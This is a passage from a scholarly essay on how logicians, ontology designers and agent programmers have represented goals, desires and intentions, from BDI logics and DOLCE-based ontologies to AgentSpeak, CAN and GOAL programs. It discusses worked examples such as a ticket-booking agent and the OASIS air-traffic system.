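The clerk's case is harder because having a ticket for train (2;13) doesn't cause the customer to have a ticket for the 13.00 from platform 2. These are the same fact under two descriptions. If something guaranteed that the customer had a ticket for the 13.00 from platform 2, the clerk could leave the pile alone. By this test, the clerk seems to intend the time and the platform after all. The disagreement may be about the word "intend", which can refer either to what the clerk is trying to bring about or to how the clerk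 thinks of it.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues develop a similar definition and use it to infer the intentions of language models and other trained systems from their behaviour. This is closer to what Edmonds wanted, because researchers can change the circumstances and see whether the system acts differently.

However, these definitions cover only the intention with which somebody acts, not intentions about the future, which were Bratman's starting point. They also require numbers for how good each outcome is, and they leave out commitment. If Anna sticks to a plan that no longer looks best, Bratman can explain why, but with these definitions we can assess her only by the value of her options.

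### Desires that conflict

Anna's wishes to take up rowing and to keep her evenings free raise a different problem, because they conflict. Suppose a logician adds a desire operator that works like GOAL and requires that Anna believe her desire worlds possible. If she has both desires, she rows and has free evenings in all her desire worlds. But she knows that she can't do both, so there are no such worlds. The logician can forbid the combination, as the two main BDI logics do for goals, or let the set of desire worlds be empty. If the set is empty, every sentence is true in all her desire worlds, because there is none in which it is false, and Anna counts as desiring everything.

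Allowing desire worlds that an agent believes impossible would help with someone who wants both to row and to have her evenings free, but believes she can't do both. It wouldn't help with someone who wants to eat a slice of cake and also wants not to, because no world satisfies both desires.

Thomason (2000), in *Desires and Defaults*, treats a desire as a default, a rule that supports a conclusion unless something blocks it, rather than as something true in every desirable world. In one of his examples, a person would like to take a long holiday and to save money, but can't do both. Defaults can conflict without contradiction, so the logic yields two sets of conclusions, called extensions, one with the holiday and one with the savings. It leaves the choice between them to the agent. Thomason calls the original desires "wishes" and those that survive in the chosen extension "wants", and he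 identifies wants with goals.

Beliefs are defaults as well, and they need priority over desires. Suppose a hiker believes it will rain and that she will get wet if it does, but she doesn't want to get wet. If her desire could override her belief, she could conclude that she will stay dry. Thomason therefore blocks any desire that conflicts with the beliefs whose conditions are already met.

Thomason then finds that this isn't enough. Suppose someone would like a decaf coffee and believes she can have one only if the café has decaf, but has no opinion about whether it does. Nothing blocks the desire, so the logic implies that she has a decaf, and therefore that the café has some. He takes such cases as a reason to combine the logic with planning, so that people get what they want through feasible actions.

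Defaults also allow a different treatment of the side-effect problem. If Anna is certain that a filling hurts, the extension in which she gets one also contains the pain. But the filling comes from a desire and the pain from a belief, so one can tell them apart by the rules that produced them, which a set of goal worlds does not record.

The drawback is that Thomason has no semantics of the usual kind, which would give him an independent standard for deciding which inferences are correct. He doubts such a semantics will be easy to devise, and for now he checks the logic against examples.

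In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason illustrate another limit with a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as she wants to keep to her diet. The logic gives one extension in which she eats the cheesecake and another in which she keeps to the diet. She might sensibly choose a low-calorie dessert instead, but this appears in neither extension because she has no direct desire for it. When defaults conflict, one wins and the other loses, whereas people often compromise. Wassel and Thomason think such cases may require fundamental changes to the approach, and leave the problem open.

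### A false picture or a visible assumption?

One can read this as evidence that the formalism imposed a false picture. People easily distinguish what they aim for from what they merely accept. The logicians adopted a notation that loses this distinction and have spent more than three decades trying to recover it. They can't claim to have discovered it, because it was familiar before they began. Creel's approval of a logic that still cannot separate equivalent descriptions also fits Edmonds's warning that researchers get used to the limits of their systems.

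Defenders can answer that the prose definition already contained the assumption. Few readers would object to "A goal is a state of affairs that the agent wants to be true", even though a state of affairs includes much that the agent doesn't want. A four-step derivation of the pain shows which assumptions produce it, and one can then change them separately. Rao and Georgeff changed the link between goals and beliefs, and Khaitovich and Özgün changed what counts as the content of an intention. In both cases, one can work out what else the change affects, such as Anna's freedom to intend a filling without a dentist.

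The defenders have the better case on side effects. Edmonds complains that goals are more than descriptions of desirable states, and the derivation gives a precise reason to agree with him. Unlike his complaint alone, the derivation also shows that some repairs work better than others.

Their case is much weaker for conflicting desires, because people already knew that desires conflict without deriving it from a logic. Rao and Georgeff knew this when they required goals to be consistent. That requirement was a reasonable simplification for goals, but it stopped being reasonable when a later paper called the same operator "desire".

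One experiment could help show how much distortion remains in the hyperintensional logic. Researchers would tell two groups of people the same story, then ask one group what the character was deciding and the other what the character intended. If the first group's answers predicted the second's in new cases, the logic's lists of relevant sentences would help explain intentions and not just record them. If people could fill in a list only after they knew the intention, the logic would explain very little.

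One could also test whether the distortion affects a program designed from a possible-worlds logic by removing a side effect that the program expects. For example, a robot might expect to scratch the floor when it moves a table. If it moves the table without scratching the floor and then goes back to make a scratch, the distortion has affected its behaviour. If no such program ever behaves like this, the fault may matter only to people who read the formulas as a theory of mind.

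Behaviour can also provide evidence about conflicting desires. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, 2023) used navigation games with two equally desirable destinations to look for signs that people commit to an intention. Across four experiments, three such signs, including persistence with a goal, appeared in human play but not in an agent driven purely by desires. This supports treating commitment as separate from desire, but it doesn't show how a logic should represent the desire a person didn't pursue.

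Asking people what counts as intentional is less straightforward. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the harm. Most said he harmed the environment intentionally. If they meant this literally, some foreseen side effects are intentional in the ordinary sense, and a logic that excludes all of them excludes too much. But they may only have wanted to avoid excusing him, and an agent can bring about an effect intentionally without intending that effect. A survey for testing these logics would also have to ask what the chairman was trying to achieve, and whether he would have acted differently if the harm had been certain to happen anyway.

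## Whether an ontology of goals can be agreed first

People who want to clarify goals before formalising them assume that the analysis can produce an account others will build on. If every careful analyst arrives at a different account, a logician who waits for an agreed one may wait forever. Several groups have published detailed accounts of goals, desires and intentions since 2004, so one can check how far they agree.

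Suppose that on Tuesday Anna decides to attend a meeting at ten on Thursday in Room 5. She would rather not go, but her manager expects her to. An account that others could build on should at least settle what kind of thing her intention is, whether it requires a desire, and what her goal is.

### What kind of thing an intention is

In *Towards a Computational Ontology of Mind*, Ferrario and Oltramari (2004) wanted programs built by different teams to be able to describe one another's mental states. They extended DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology that divides things into endurants and perdurants. An endurant, such as a table or a person, is wholly present whenever it exists. A perdurant, such as a concert, happens over time and has earlier and later parts.

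In their extension, Anna's intending is a state, which is a kind of perdurant. The state is about a mental object, an endurant that exists only in her mind. A colleague who intends to go to the same meeting has a different mental object, because no mental object can belong to two agents.

The axioms also let a belief stay in memory when the agent isn't thinking about it, but they make the object of an intention last exactly as long as the state of intending. Ferrario and Oltramari say that a sleeping agent can have a stored belief without being in any mental state about it. If a sleeping agent isn't in a state of intending either, Anna's intention disappears when she falls asleep on Wednesday night, and she needs a new one on Thursday morning. They could answer that the state of intending continues during sleep, but then the state of believing presumably does too, and beliefs wouldn't need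 a special axiom.

*Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention* (Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier, 2020) avoids the problem by classing intentions as dispositions. A disposition is a property like fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. Anna's intention is a disposition that she realises by going to the meeting, and she has it even while she sleeps. Beliefs and desires are dispositions too, but mental processes, rather than actions, realise them. A completely paralysed man can believe that pressing a button will turn on the heater, so the belief can't simply be a disposition to press it.

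Toyoshima and colleagues mostly limit themselves to dispositions that always take effect once triggered. They also consider the idea that a belief triggers an intention, as when Anna realises that it is time to leave. If the lift then gets stuck, her belief has triggered her intention, but she still doesn't attend. They say that intentions can be blocked, so they probably need a looser kind of disposition, which they mention as a possible extension.

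*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* presents a newer ontology, also aligned with the DOLCE family. Its designers class beliefs, desires and intentions as endurants, and only the processes that form or change them as perdurants. Ferrario and Oltramari had classed all three states as perdurants. Part of this disagreement is verbal, since an engineer could match an "intention" in the newer ontology with a "mental object" in the older one. But the newer ontology gives each intention its own period of validity, and no axiom ties that period to whether Anna is thinking about the meeting.

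The designers use a belief about a meeting at 10 a.m. in Room 5 to show that mental states can have parts. If the room changes, a program can update that part of the belief and leave the time alone. But under the axiom about parts, every part of an intention must itself be an intention, and nothing can be both an intention and a belief. So an intention cannot have a belief as a part, a consequence the designers don't discuss. Paglieri and Castelfranchi think intentions do have beliefs as parts. Toyoshima and colleagues show how to write a theory of this kind as an axiom, although they don't adopt it.

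### Whether an intention needs a desire

Castelfranchi would probably say that Anna intends to attend out of duty, without any desire to. Three of these ontologies rule this out.

Ferrario and Oltramari define mental objects by where they come from. A percept depends on no other mental object. A belief comes directly from a percept, a desire directly from a belief, and an intention directly from a desire. Their example is Neo in the film *The Matrix*. Something he perceives leads to a belief that the world is an illusion. Because of this belief he desires to follow two other characters, and because of that desire he intends to swallow a red pill.

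The definitions misclassify beliefs that come from other beliefs. Anna looks at the agenda, believes that it has two items, and infers that the meeting will be short. The inferred belief comes directly from a belief rather than a percept, so by definition it is a desire. Anna may want a short meeting, but if the agenda had twenty items, she would by the same definition desire a long one. The definitions also fail for intentions that serve other intentions. If Anna intends to set an alarm because she intends to attend, the new intention comes directly from an intention, so it doesn't count as a belief, a desire or an intention. To classify it as an intention, one would have to insert a desire to set the alarm between the two.

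Toyoshima and colleagues treat every intention as the output of a decision process that must include an active belief and an active desire. They point out that requiring a desire commits them to one side of a philosophical dispute over whether a moral belief can move someone to act without any desire. A reader who wants to stay neutral can remove the desire requirement from one axiom, which allows someone to decide to act because they believe they ought to.

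They do the same for several theories of desire. If desiring something means believing that it is good, one adds an axiom that makes desires a kind of belief. If an intention is just a desire that moves someone to act in the right circumstances, as Sinhababu holds, one makes intentions a kind of desire and drops the axiom that only mental processes realise desires. The parties can then see which axioms they disagree about, although this doesn't settle who is right.

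In the newer DOLCE-based ontology, every intention fulfils some desire. More strangely, its axioms also require every belief to motivate some desire and support some intention. If Anna believes that the Danube flows through Vienna, she must desire something and intend something because of it. The designers presumably meant that beliefs *can* do this. But if nobody has recorded a suitable desire and intention, a program that reasons with the ontology will infer that they exist instead of reporting an error.

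Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, reject the picture of separate states. They argue that desires, goals and intentions are all aspects of one thing, an acceptable outcome, and they compute all three from rankings. Suppose Anna's ranking for Thursday is:

join by video ⊙ go to Room 5 ⊙ read the minutes

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". All three outcomes are desires, because she would accept any of them. Her goal is the one she ranks highest, joining by video. Her intention is the best outcome that her beliefs don't rule out, so if she believes that Room 5 has no video link, she intends to go to Room 5. A "social intention" must also not break any rule. If the company had barred her from the room, her social intention would be to read the minutes.

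Anna therefore desires and intends to go to Room 5, but her goal is something else, which she knows she can't have. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, by contrast, whatever an agent intends is also one of her goals, and she must believe her goals are possible.

Governatori and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend what she doesn't desire, for example when she learns that the outcome she preferred is impossible and settles for its opposite, which her stronger preferences had excluded. But this doesn't explain how duty could give rise to an intention, because in their logic an obligation can block a social intention but can't produce one. If attending isn't already somewhere on Anna's list, her manager's instructions won't add it.

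### What a goal is

In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2010), Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Gordon start from goals and say little about desires or intentions as separate states. They set out to formalise "the way people think they think", not how minds actually work. They treat a goal as a relation between an agent and a state or event, which may never come about. They don't define this relation, but they limit what it can mean with axioms.

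The main axiom is about the means to a goal. If Anna has the goal of being at the meeting and believes that taking the lift will get her there, then her wanting to be there normally causes her to want to take the lift. The axiom includes "normally" because she could take the stairs. It derives wants only from effects back to their causes, so it doesn't imply that someone who wants a filling has the pain as a goal.

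They define trying and succeeding in terms of goals. An agent tries to achieve something if she does an action because it is a subgoal of that thing, and she succeeds if her trying brings it about. They describe a student who studies for a final exam, gets zero, and passes the course anyway because the professor gives everybody an A as a political protest. The student tried to pass and did pass, but didn't succeed in passing, because the studying didn't bring it about.

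Hobbs and Gordon also assume that all of an agent's goals serve a single one, "thriving", which they leave undefined because people and cultures differ so much about it. Anna's duty fits easily if she believes that attending the meeting will help her thrive. But nearly anything else she might do would fit on the same condition, so the assumption does little to explain why she goes.

In the newer DOLCE-based ontology, a goal is a description of what a plan is meant to achieve rather than a mental state, so Anna and her colleague can have the same one. Biccheri's (2020) thesis on designing public services, *Needs as Mental Attitudes*, also uses DOLCE but makes a goal a mental state again, namely a desire or a need that the agent has selected from several. On this account, a need is always a means to something else. A parent's need might be about the concept "receiving a child benefit", and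 any payment that fits the concept would satisfy it. Many people can share such a concept, whereas Ferrario and Oltramari's mental objects are private.

For Anna, the accounts come out as follows:

| Account | Her intention | Must she have a desire? | Her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrario and Oltramari | A state she is in, about a private mental object | Yes, beforehand | What she desires |
| Hobbs and Gordon | Not separate from her goals and plans | No separate notion of desire | An event she wants to happen |
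| Governatori and colleagues | The best outcome her beliefs don't rule out | Usually, but not always | The outcome she ranks highest, even if impossible |
| Toyoshima and colleagues | A disposition to act | Yes, while deciding | Not defined |
| *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology* | A lasting mental state | Yes, one that it fulfils | A description that her plan addresses |

These researchers don't even agree on which conclusions about intention are mistakes. Logicians have worked for decades to avoid the conclusion that a dental patient intends the pain, but Governatori and colleagues say that a patient who knows the pain is necessary for getting better does intend it. Their logic also derives intentions from beliefs about what an action will cause. If Anna intends to go to a meeting and believes that going means missing lunch, then she intends to miss lunch, unless another of her rules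 opposes this.

### Could evidence settle it?

The reasons offered for these definitions are mostly philosophical. Ferrario and Oltramari combine the BDI tradition with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking is computation on mental representations. They chose these two because both were influential and suited to computers. Toyoshima and colleagues argue from invented cases such as the paralysed man. Governatori and colleagues argue from intuitions, then prove that the time needed to compute an agent's desires, goals and intentions grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. This result is useful to programmers, but it doesn't show that the account of goals is right, because a wrong account could be just as fast to compute.

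Hobbs and Gordon started with data from ordinary language and from people's descriptions of their strategies. They found 27 concepts for different types of goals, including curiosity, which they analyse as the goal of knowing something. Starting with data made them somewhat less likely to leave out a category that people commonly use. But they add that a workable theory can't follow the data "slavishly". They also don't test, in their 2010 paper, whether people draw the inferences that the axioms predict.

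*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology* lists 18 questions that its ontology should be able to answer, drawn from the literature, expert advice and stories about a student called Mark. It then describes automated tests of the ontology. One of the questions is which desire a particular intention fulfils. This assumes that the intention fulfils some desire, so passing the test shows that the ontology meets its design requirements but is no evidence that every intention fulfils a desire.

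The ontology's designers also ran a small trial in which the language model GPT-4o checked nine cases for inconsistencies, once with the ontology in its prompt and once without. With the ontology, it reported additional inconsistencies in two cases, and its conclusions in the other seven were the same. In the example they describe, the model flagged checking into a hotel while at home both times, but flagged buying water filters while at work only when it had the ontology. People can order water filters from work, so the second objection may be a new mistake rather than an improvement. The designers call the results preliminary and say that the trial doesn't fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's wording.

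### Every formalism carries an ontology

All these accounts of goals and intentions are at least partly formalisations. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) argue in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* that choosing any representation of the world means making ontological commitments. They compare these commitments to a strong pair of glasses, which brings some things into focus and blurs others.

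The commitments start with the choice of a formalism, and later decisions add more. MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, used rules that linked symptoms to diseases. Another program, INTERNIST, used frames, which are structured descriptions of typical cases, so its designers thought of diagnosis as matching a patient to a typical disease. They then chose to group diseases by organ. Finally, they had to decide what to include, such as whether alcoholism is a disease, which doctors themselves debated.

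The accounts of intention show the same effect. Toyoshima and colleagues wanted to state that whenever someone fully realises a belief, the process includes an active belief. In OWL, a standard language for ontologies on the web, they had to write a separate axiom for every individual belief. OWL relations connect only two things, while Ferrario and Oltramari's "aboutness" connects an agent, a state, a mental object and a time. In Governatori and colleagues' language, a ranking can contain only simple statements and their negations, so Anna can't rank "go to Room 5 or send a colleague" as one outcome.

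Possible-worlds logic has commitments of its own. Biccheri points out that BDI logicians treat what an agent intends as a proposition and then write about agents achieving it. But people achieve results, not propositions, which are only true or false. The logicians' semantics allows this usage because it treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and acting can be understood as bringing about one of them. Biccheri objects that they also rely on another notion of a proposition, as the content of a thought, without explaining it.

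Conceptual analysis may still come first in some cases. Davis and colleagues think that an ontology's concepts are what matter, and that people can write the same concepts in many notations. Castelfranchi noticed that duties aren't desires by thinking about cases, and he could have said so in almost any language. English has commitments too, since the noun "goal" makes it easy to think of goals as things in people's heads. A supporter of early clarification can admit that no language is neutral and still argue that choosing one's commitments is better than inheriting them. Davis and colleagues would agree, because they think a careful choice helps people concentrate on what matters for the task.

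*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology* notes that some BDI systems treat goals as a kind of desire, but rejects this so that several agents can share a goal. Anyone who disagrees can see the choice and the reason for it. The paper gives no comparable reason for requiring every intention to fulfil a desire, which is the commitment that misdescribes Anna. That requirement seems to be inherited from the BDI tradition.

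The same designers deliberately chose not to forbid incompatible intentions, so that agents could have them "before committing". This seems a poor choice, because they define an intention as a commitment. If Anna hasn't yet committed herself to either of two meetings at ten on Thursday, by their definition she doesn't intend to attend either.

### What agreement would look like

So far, these researchers have reused one another's general categories much more than their accounts of intention. The 2025 ontology paper cites both Ferrario and Oltramari's work and Toyoshima and colleagues'. Its ontology reuses existing patterns for events, situations, plans and time, but has its own definitions of belief, desire and intention. Some of its designers have also connected an early version to SEMAS, a platform for rule-based agents, though this is not independent reuse.

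Ferrario's later work is perhaps more telling. Biccheri, Ferrario and Porello analysed needs within DOLCE, and Biccheri's thesis develops that analysis. It still treats mental states as private and as happening over time, but it no longer defines desires by their origin in beliefs. If one of the original authors moved on to different definitions, a logician in 2004 would have been unwise to treat the first set as settled. Ferrario and Oltramari had themselves called their ontology preliminary. They did not expect everyone to accept one account, and hoped eventually to build modules for different philosophical positions and connect them formally.

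Translating between ontologies may be a better aim than agreeing on one. Two programs can cooperate without sharing a definition of "intention" if each can tell which definition the other is using and translate it. One could test this by giving two teams different ontologies and having their agents exchange messages about people's plans. One agent might report that Anna intends to go to Room 5, and the other would have to predict what she will do if her manager no longer expects her, or if somebody installs a video link. An agent that uses Governatori and colleagues' rankings should expect her to switch to video, but only if the message included her ranking as well as her intention.

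If outside teams repeatedly used one ontology for such tasks without changing its definitions, this would be good evidence that it is useful for communication. It wouldn't show that the ontology is true of people, because teams can adopt a convention just because everyone else uses it. Independent agreement would be better evidence, for example if researchers who started from language data, psychological experiments and robot design all found that they needed to separate duties from desires.

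Continued disagreement about an ontology of goals wouldn't prove that the concepts are confused. Hobbs and Gordon want to capture everyday reasoning, Biccheri wants to match citizens with services, and Governatori and colleagues want agents that can compute what to do when their first choice is unavailable. They may need different notions of a goal, just as a doctor and an insurance company may need different lists of diseases.

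## Whether working programs test the concepts

People can disagree for years about whether a goal is a mental state or a description, but an engineer who builds an agent has to choose a concept of a goal and see how the program behaves. Engineers have been building BDI programs since the 1980s, so if a mistaken concept of a goal makes programs misbehave, they have had time to notice. Whether BDI logic contributed to these programs is a separate question, since their designers could have taken the terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" from Bratman and ignored the formulas.

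### A program buys a ticket

Suppose Anna asks a booking program for a ticket to her sister's town on Friday evening. The programmer has written two plans for such requests, one for the 6.10 train and one for the coach.

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff describe how such a program works in the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor, dMARS. The program's beliefs are a list of simple facts about the present, such as "the 6.10 is running", without any "or" or "if". Each plan has a trigger, a precondition and a body, which lists actions and subgoals. The program then goes through these steps:

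1. Anna's request arrives as an event and joins a queue.
2. The event triggers both plans, and the program checks their preconditions against its beliefs. The train and the coach are both running, so it could use either plan.
3. It picks the train plan and starts a new stack with this plan at the bottom. The stack is the intention.
4. The plan begins with a subgoal, to reserve a seat. This is another event, and the program puts the plan it triggers on top of the stack.
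5. The program carries out one step, takes in any news and starts the cycle again. When it finishes a plan, it goes back to the one underneath.

Rao modelled the language AgentSpeak(L) on these systems in 1996, and it works in much the same way. In all three, a goal is an event that triggers plans, and the stack doesn't have to describe the state of affairs Anna wanted.

"Intention" can mean even less than this. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues design an underlying language for several BDI languages, so that one tool can check programs written in any of them. In this language, a program that perceives something new stores the event as an intention with no plan attached. A program that has just detected rain therefore has an intention before it has chosen any response. This is a convenient way to organise a program, but it has little to do with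 commitment.

### Where the program departs from the logics

While the program is reserving a seat, Anna's sister gives her a ticket, and this is added to the program's beliefs. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent can't keep an achievement goal that it believes it has achieved. But the booking program has no record of what the reservation is for, so it buys a second ticket. As de Silva and colleagues explain, goals of this kind are generally independent of the agent's beliefs, so no change in them makes the program drop the goals.

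If the railway instead cancels the 6.10, Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic requires an agent that accepts this news to drop its intention to take the train. AgentSpeak, however, checks a plan's precondition only when it adopts the plan, so the program keeps trying to pay until some step fails. (In Jadex, another BDI language, programmers can add conditions that the program rechecks at every step.) After the failure, many BDI systems will try the coach plan without further instructions. Neither of the main logics has a rule that would make Anna think of the coach, so the program does better in this respect.

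An unconfirmed rumour of a cancellation makes Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent give up the train, but not the agent in the other logic. In many BDI languages, the belief list contains only positive facts, and the program treats anything missing from it as false. "The 6.10 is running" is either on the list or not, so the program can't be unsure and the difference between the logics disappears. Jason, a later version of AgentSpeak, can also record that something is false, so a program can be unsure when it has recorded neither the fact nor its negation.

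*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* describes BDI implementations as reasoning in accordance with BDI logic. The booking program is a fairly ordinary BDI program, but its reasoning does not follow that logic.

### States to reach and procedures to run

In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues traced mistakes like the second ticket to a missing description of the goal. A declarative goal describes the state the agent wants to reach, and a procedural goal is a set of plans to run. Designers had preferred procedural goals because they avoid lengthy deliberation when the world is changing quickly. But a program with only plans can't check whether it has already achieved the goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals conflict.

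Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and then onto a table with food on it. Once it is on the chair, somebody moves the chair away from the table. The cat makes a new plan to go by way of a shelf, but finds food on the shelf and eats there instead of continuing to the table. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have carried out its original plan perfectly but failed to achieve its goal, because the table would have been empty.

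To get this behaviour, Winikoff and colleagues add a construct to a small language called CAN:

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

The program means "achieve *s* using the plans *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". If *s* or *f* is true at the start, it does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from *P* and stops as soon as *s* or *f* becomes true. If the plan ends and both are still false, the program starts on *P* again, whether the plan succeeded or failed.

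For Anna's request, *s* could be "Anna has a valid ticket" and *f* could be "nothing is running on Friday". The program now stops the purchase when her sister gives her a ticket. If the booking site takes money for a cancelled train, the train plan has succeeded but Anna still has no valid ticket, so the program tries again and finds the coach.

The construct also exposes the logicians' assumption behind the example of Helmut Kohl on Everest, that agents eventually give up. Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) does not guarantee this. If the booking site is down all weekend, *s* and *f* both remain false and the program keeps trying forever, unless the programmer has included a deadline in *f*. This follows from the rules, so nobody has to run the program to discover it. But a programmer has to decide when the agent gives up instead of just assuming that it will, as a logician can.

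Running a program can catch simpler mistakes. The cat's plan for finding food has the precondition that the cat already believes there is food somewhere. The story gives the cat this belief, but the worked example's list of initial beliefs leaves it out. A cat with only the listed beliefs would never start the plan. If the program treated missing facts as false, the cat would conclude that there was no food and give up before looking. A program can't supply the missing belief, as readers who know the story probably will without noticing.

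In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues observed that the "commitments", "intentions" and "goals" of several agent languages were all structures built from actions, so nobody could use a logic of beliefs and goals to verify programs written in those languages. Their own language, GOAL, stores beliefs and goals as sentences in two separate databases. The beliefs must be consistent. A goal must not contradict itself or follow from the beliefs, and anything that follows logically from a goal is also a goal unless the agent already believes it.

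GOAL does not represent goals by possible worlds, and two of the problems that troubled the logicians don't arise. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema, because it might achieve one after the other, and this doesn't give it the goal of being in both places at once. Anna's goal of getting a filling also doesn't give her the goal of being in pain, because pain follows from a filling only with the help of a belief, and GOAL doesn't use beliefs to derive new goals.

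An older problem remains. An agent with the goal of posting a letter also has the goal that the letter be posted or burned, unless it believes that one of these has already happened. A GOAL program chooses actions by testing its belief and goal databases, so a careless rule about the second goal could make the agent burn the letter.

The different kinds of goal lead to different behaviour:

| Type of goal | Anna's sister sends a ticket | The railway cancels the 6.10 | The booking site stays down |
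|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural, as in AgentSpeak | Buys another ticket | Continues until a step fails, then may try the coach | Runs out of plans and fails |
| Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) in CAN | Stops, having succeeded | Tries the coach once the train plan ends | Retries forever unless *f* includes a deadline |
| Declarative, as in GOAL | Removes the goal | Keeps the goal and tries the coach if a rule provides for it | Keeps the goal until a rule drops it |

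Descriptions of goals also help a program look for conflicts, which the main BDI logics rule out. The simplest schedulers take steps from each intention in turn without checking for conflicts. If Anna also asked to be in a meeting until seven, such a program could book both the meeting and the train.

Winikoff and colleagues show that even a program that checks for conflicts can miss one. Suppose a robot has 50 units of energy. A new goal needs 20 units, and an existing goal has two subgoals that need 25 each. The new goal fits alongside either subgoal, but all three together need 70 units. As with someone who plans three trips with money for two, the remedy is to add up the requirements of the whole plan.

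### More kinds of goal

Programmers soon needed other distinctions. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham (2007) presented one language that combined event goals, declarative goals and goals that require planning ahead. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) wrote *Goals in Agent Systems* to organise the many variants that had appeared.

One important variant is the maintenance goal, a goal to keep something true. De Silva and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep its battery charged and starts acting on this goal when the charge falls below 20 per cent. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal can't represent this, just as it couldn't represent Anna's commitment to remaining a non-smoker. A philosopher might overlook maintenance goals for a while, but someone building a robot would soon notice the omission because the robot would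 run out of charge and stop moving.

Programs also have to interrupt what they are doing. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, specify how an agent can drop, abort, suspend and resume its goals. They claim to be the first to specify how to abort and suspend all the common types of goal, including maintenance goals.

Suppose the booking program has reserved Anna's seat when she asks it to wait until she has spoken to her manager. She hasn't given up the goal, so the program should suspend it rather than delete it. Someone has to decide whether the program keeps the seat in the meantime, and when it resumes, it should check that the train is still running. If Anna cancels the request, the program should release the seat. In the two main BDI logics, an agent either has a goal or doesn't, so they don't distinguish a suspended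 goal from an active one or describe the steps for resuming or cancelling one. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's theory does slightly better, because it has a "waiting room" for goals.

These distinctions may be discoveries about goals or just convenient ways to organise a program. One test is whether ignoring a distinction leads to behaviour that anyone would call a mistake, regardless of how the programmer stores the information.

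By this test, the distinction between reaching a state and running a procedure is about goals, because a program that ignores it can't avoid buying a second ticket. Whether a language has a special data structure for declarative goals is a matter of convenience. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge show that programmers can build various kinds of declarative goal out of ordinary AgentSpeak plans, so a program can avoid the second purchase with or without that structure.

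Other distinctions look more like conveniences. Dennis and colleagues start with four types of goal: achieving something, performing a procedure, maintaining a state and querying the beliefs. In their common language, the same rules handle achieve and query goals, and perform goals need only a small change. Only maintenance goals need entirely separate treatment.

Even the genuine distinctions were not completely new. Cohen and Levesque's goals were already about states in 1990, so programmers had partly returned to an idea that logicians had kept. Castelfranchi distinguishes missing a rowing course from attending it without learning to row. This is almost the same as the distinction between a failed plan and a failed goal, which Winikoff and colleagues had built into a program twelve years earlier. It is some evidence for the distinction that people who analyse minds and people who build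 programs both arrived at it, but the evidence is weaker because Winikoff and colleagues took their requirements for goals partly from BDI theory.

Suspending a goal, which means keeping it without pursuing it, is probably the best example of something that the main BDI logics missed and programming made hard to ignore. Still, people already know from everyday experience, such as putting off a holiday, that this is possible. A working program can show that a distinction is useful, but finding out how people suspend goals requires studying people.

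### How much of the logic reached the programs

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, conclude that the practical and formal approaches developed separately and "neither fertilized the other". They add that researchers had not agreed on a logical account of intention, and that few formal approaches dealt with revising intentions or with conflicting desires. The criticism is notable because Herzig and Lorini had themselves worked on such logics for years.

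De Silva and colleagues give nearly the opposite account. In their survey, new ideas in semantics led to new features in languages and architectures, and vice versa.

The two accounts conflict less once one distinguishes the kinds of semantics they discuss. An agent language usually has an operational semantics, a set of rules for how the program's state changes at each step, such as the rules for Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*). Such rules have clearly helped designers. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)*, for instance, builds a precise computational model of the language and identifies some omissions in Rao's original account. But this formalises a program and doesn't require possible worlds, whereas Herzig and colleagues' complaint is about logics of belief, desire and intention.

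Rao and Georgeff worked on both the logic and the programs, but their 1995 paper opens by saying that theory and implementation had proceeded "with little or no connection between them". To connect them, they describe an ideal program that generates options, deliberates, updates its intentions, acts, takes in events, and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. They say it captures the theory faithfully, but nobody could build it, because its agent's beliefs, desires and intentions include all their logical consequences, which no algorithm can compute in every case.

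The practical version therefore uses lists of facts, ready-made plans and stacks. Rao and Georgeff say its main loop is identical to the ideal version's. Winikoff and colleagues in effect disagree, arguing that a program without descriptions of its goals can't determine when to drop them.

The best example of a logical idea in use is OASIS, an air-traffic system that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind. One agent worked out the best landing sequence and committed to it single-mindedly. It kept the sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its landing time. If the wind changed but the aircraft could still land on time, the agent did not recalculate, although classical decision theory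 would have required it to.

This is close to the definition of single-minded commitment in the 1991 logic, but the timing differs. Suppose the fifth aircraft in the queue can no longer meet its time. An agent that followed the logic would no longer believe that the whole sequence could succeed, so it would have to drop the sequence immediately. The OASIS agent, as Rao and Georgeff describe it, waits until that aircraft is next, which could be a sensible policy, since the wind may change again by then.

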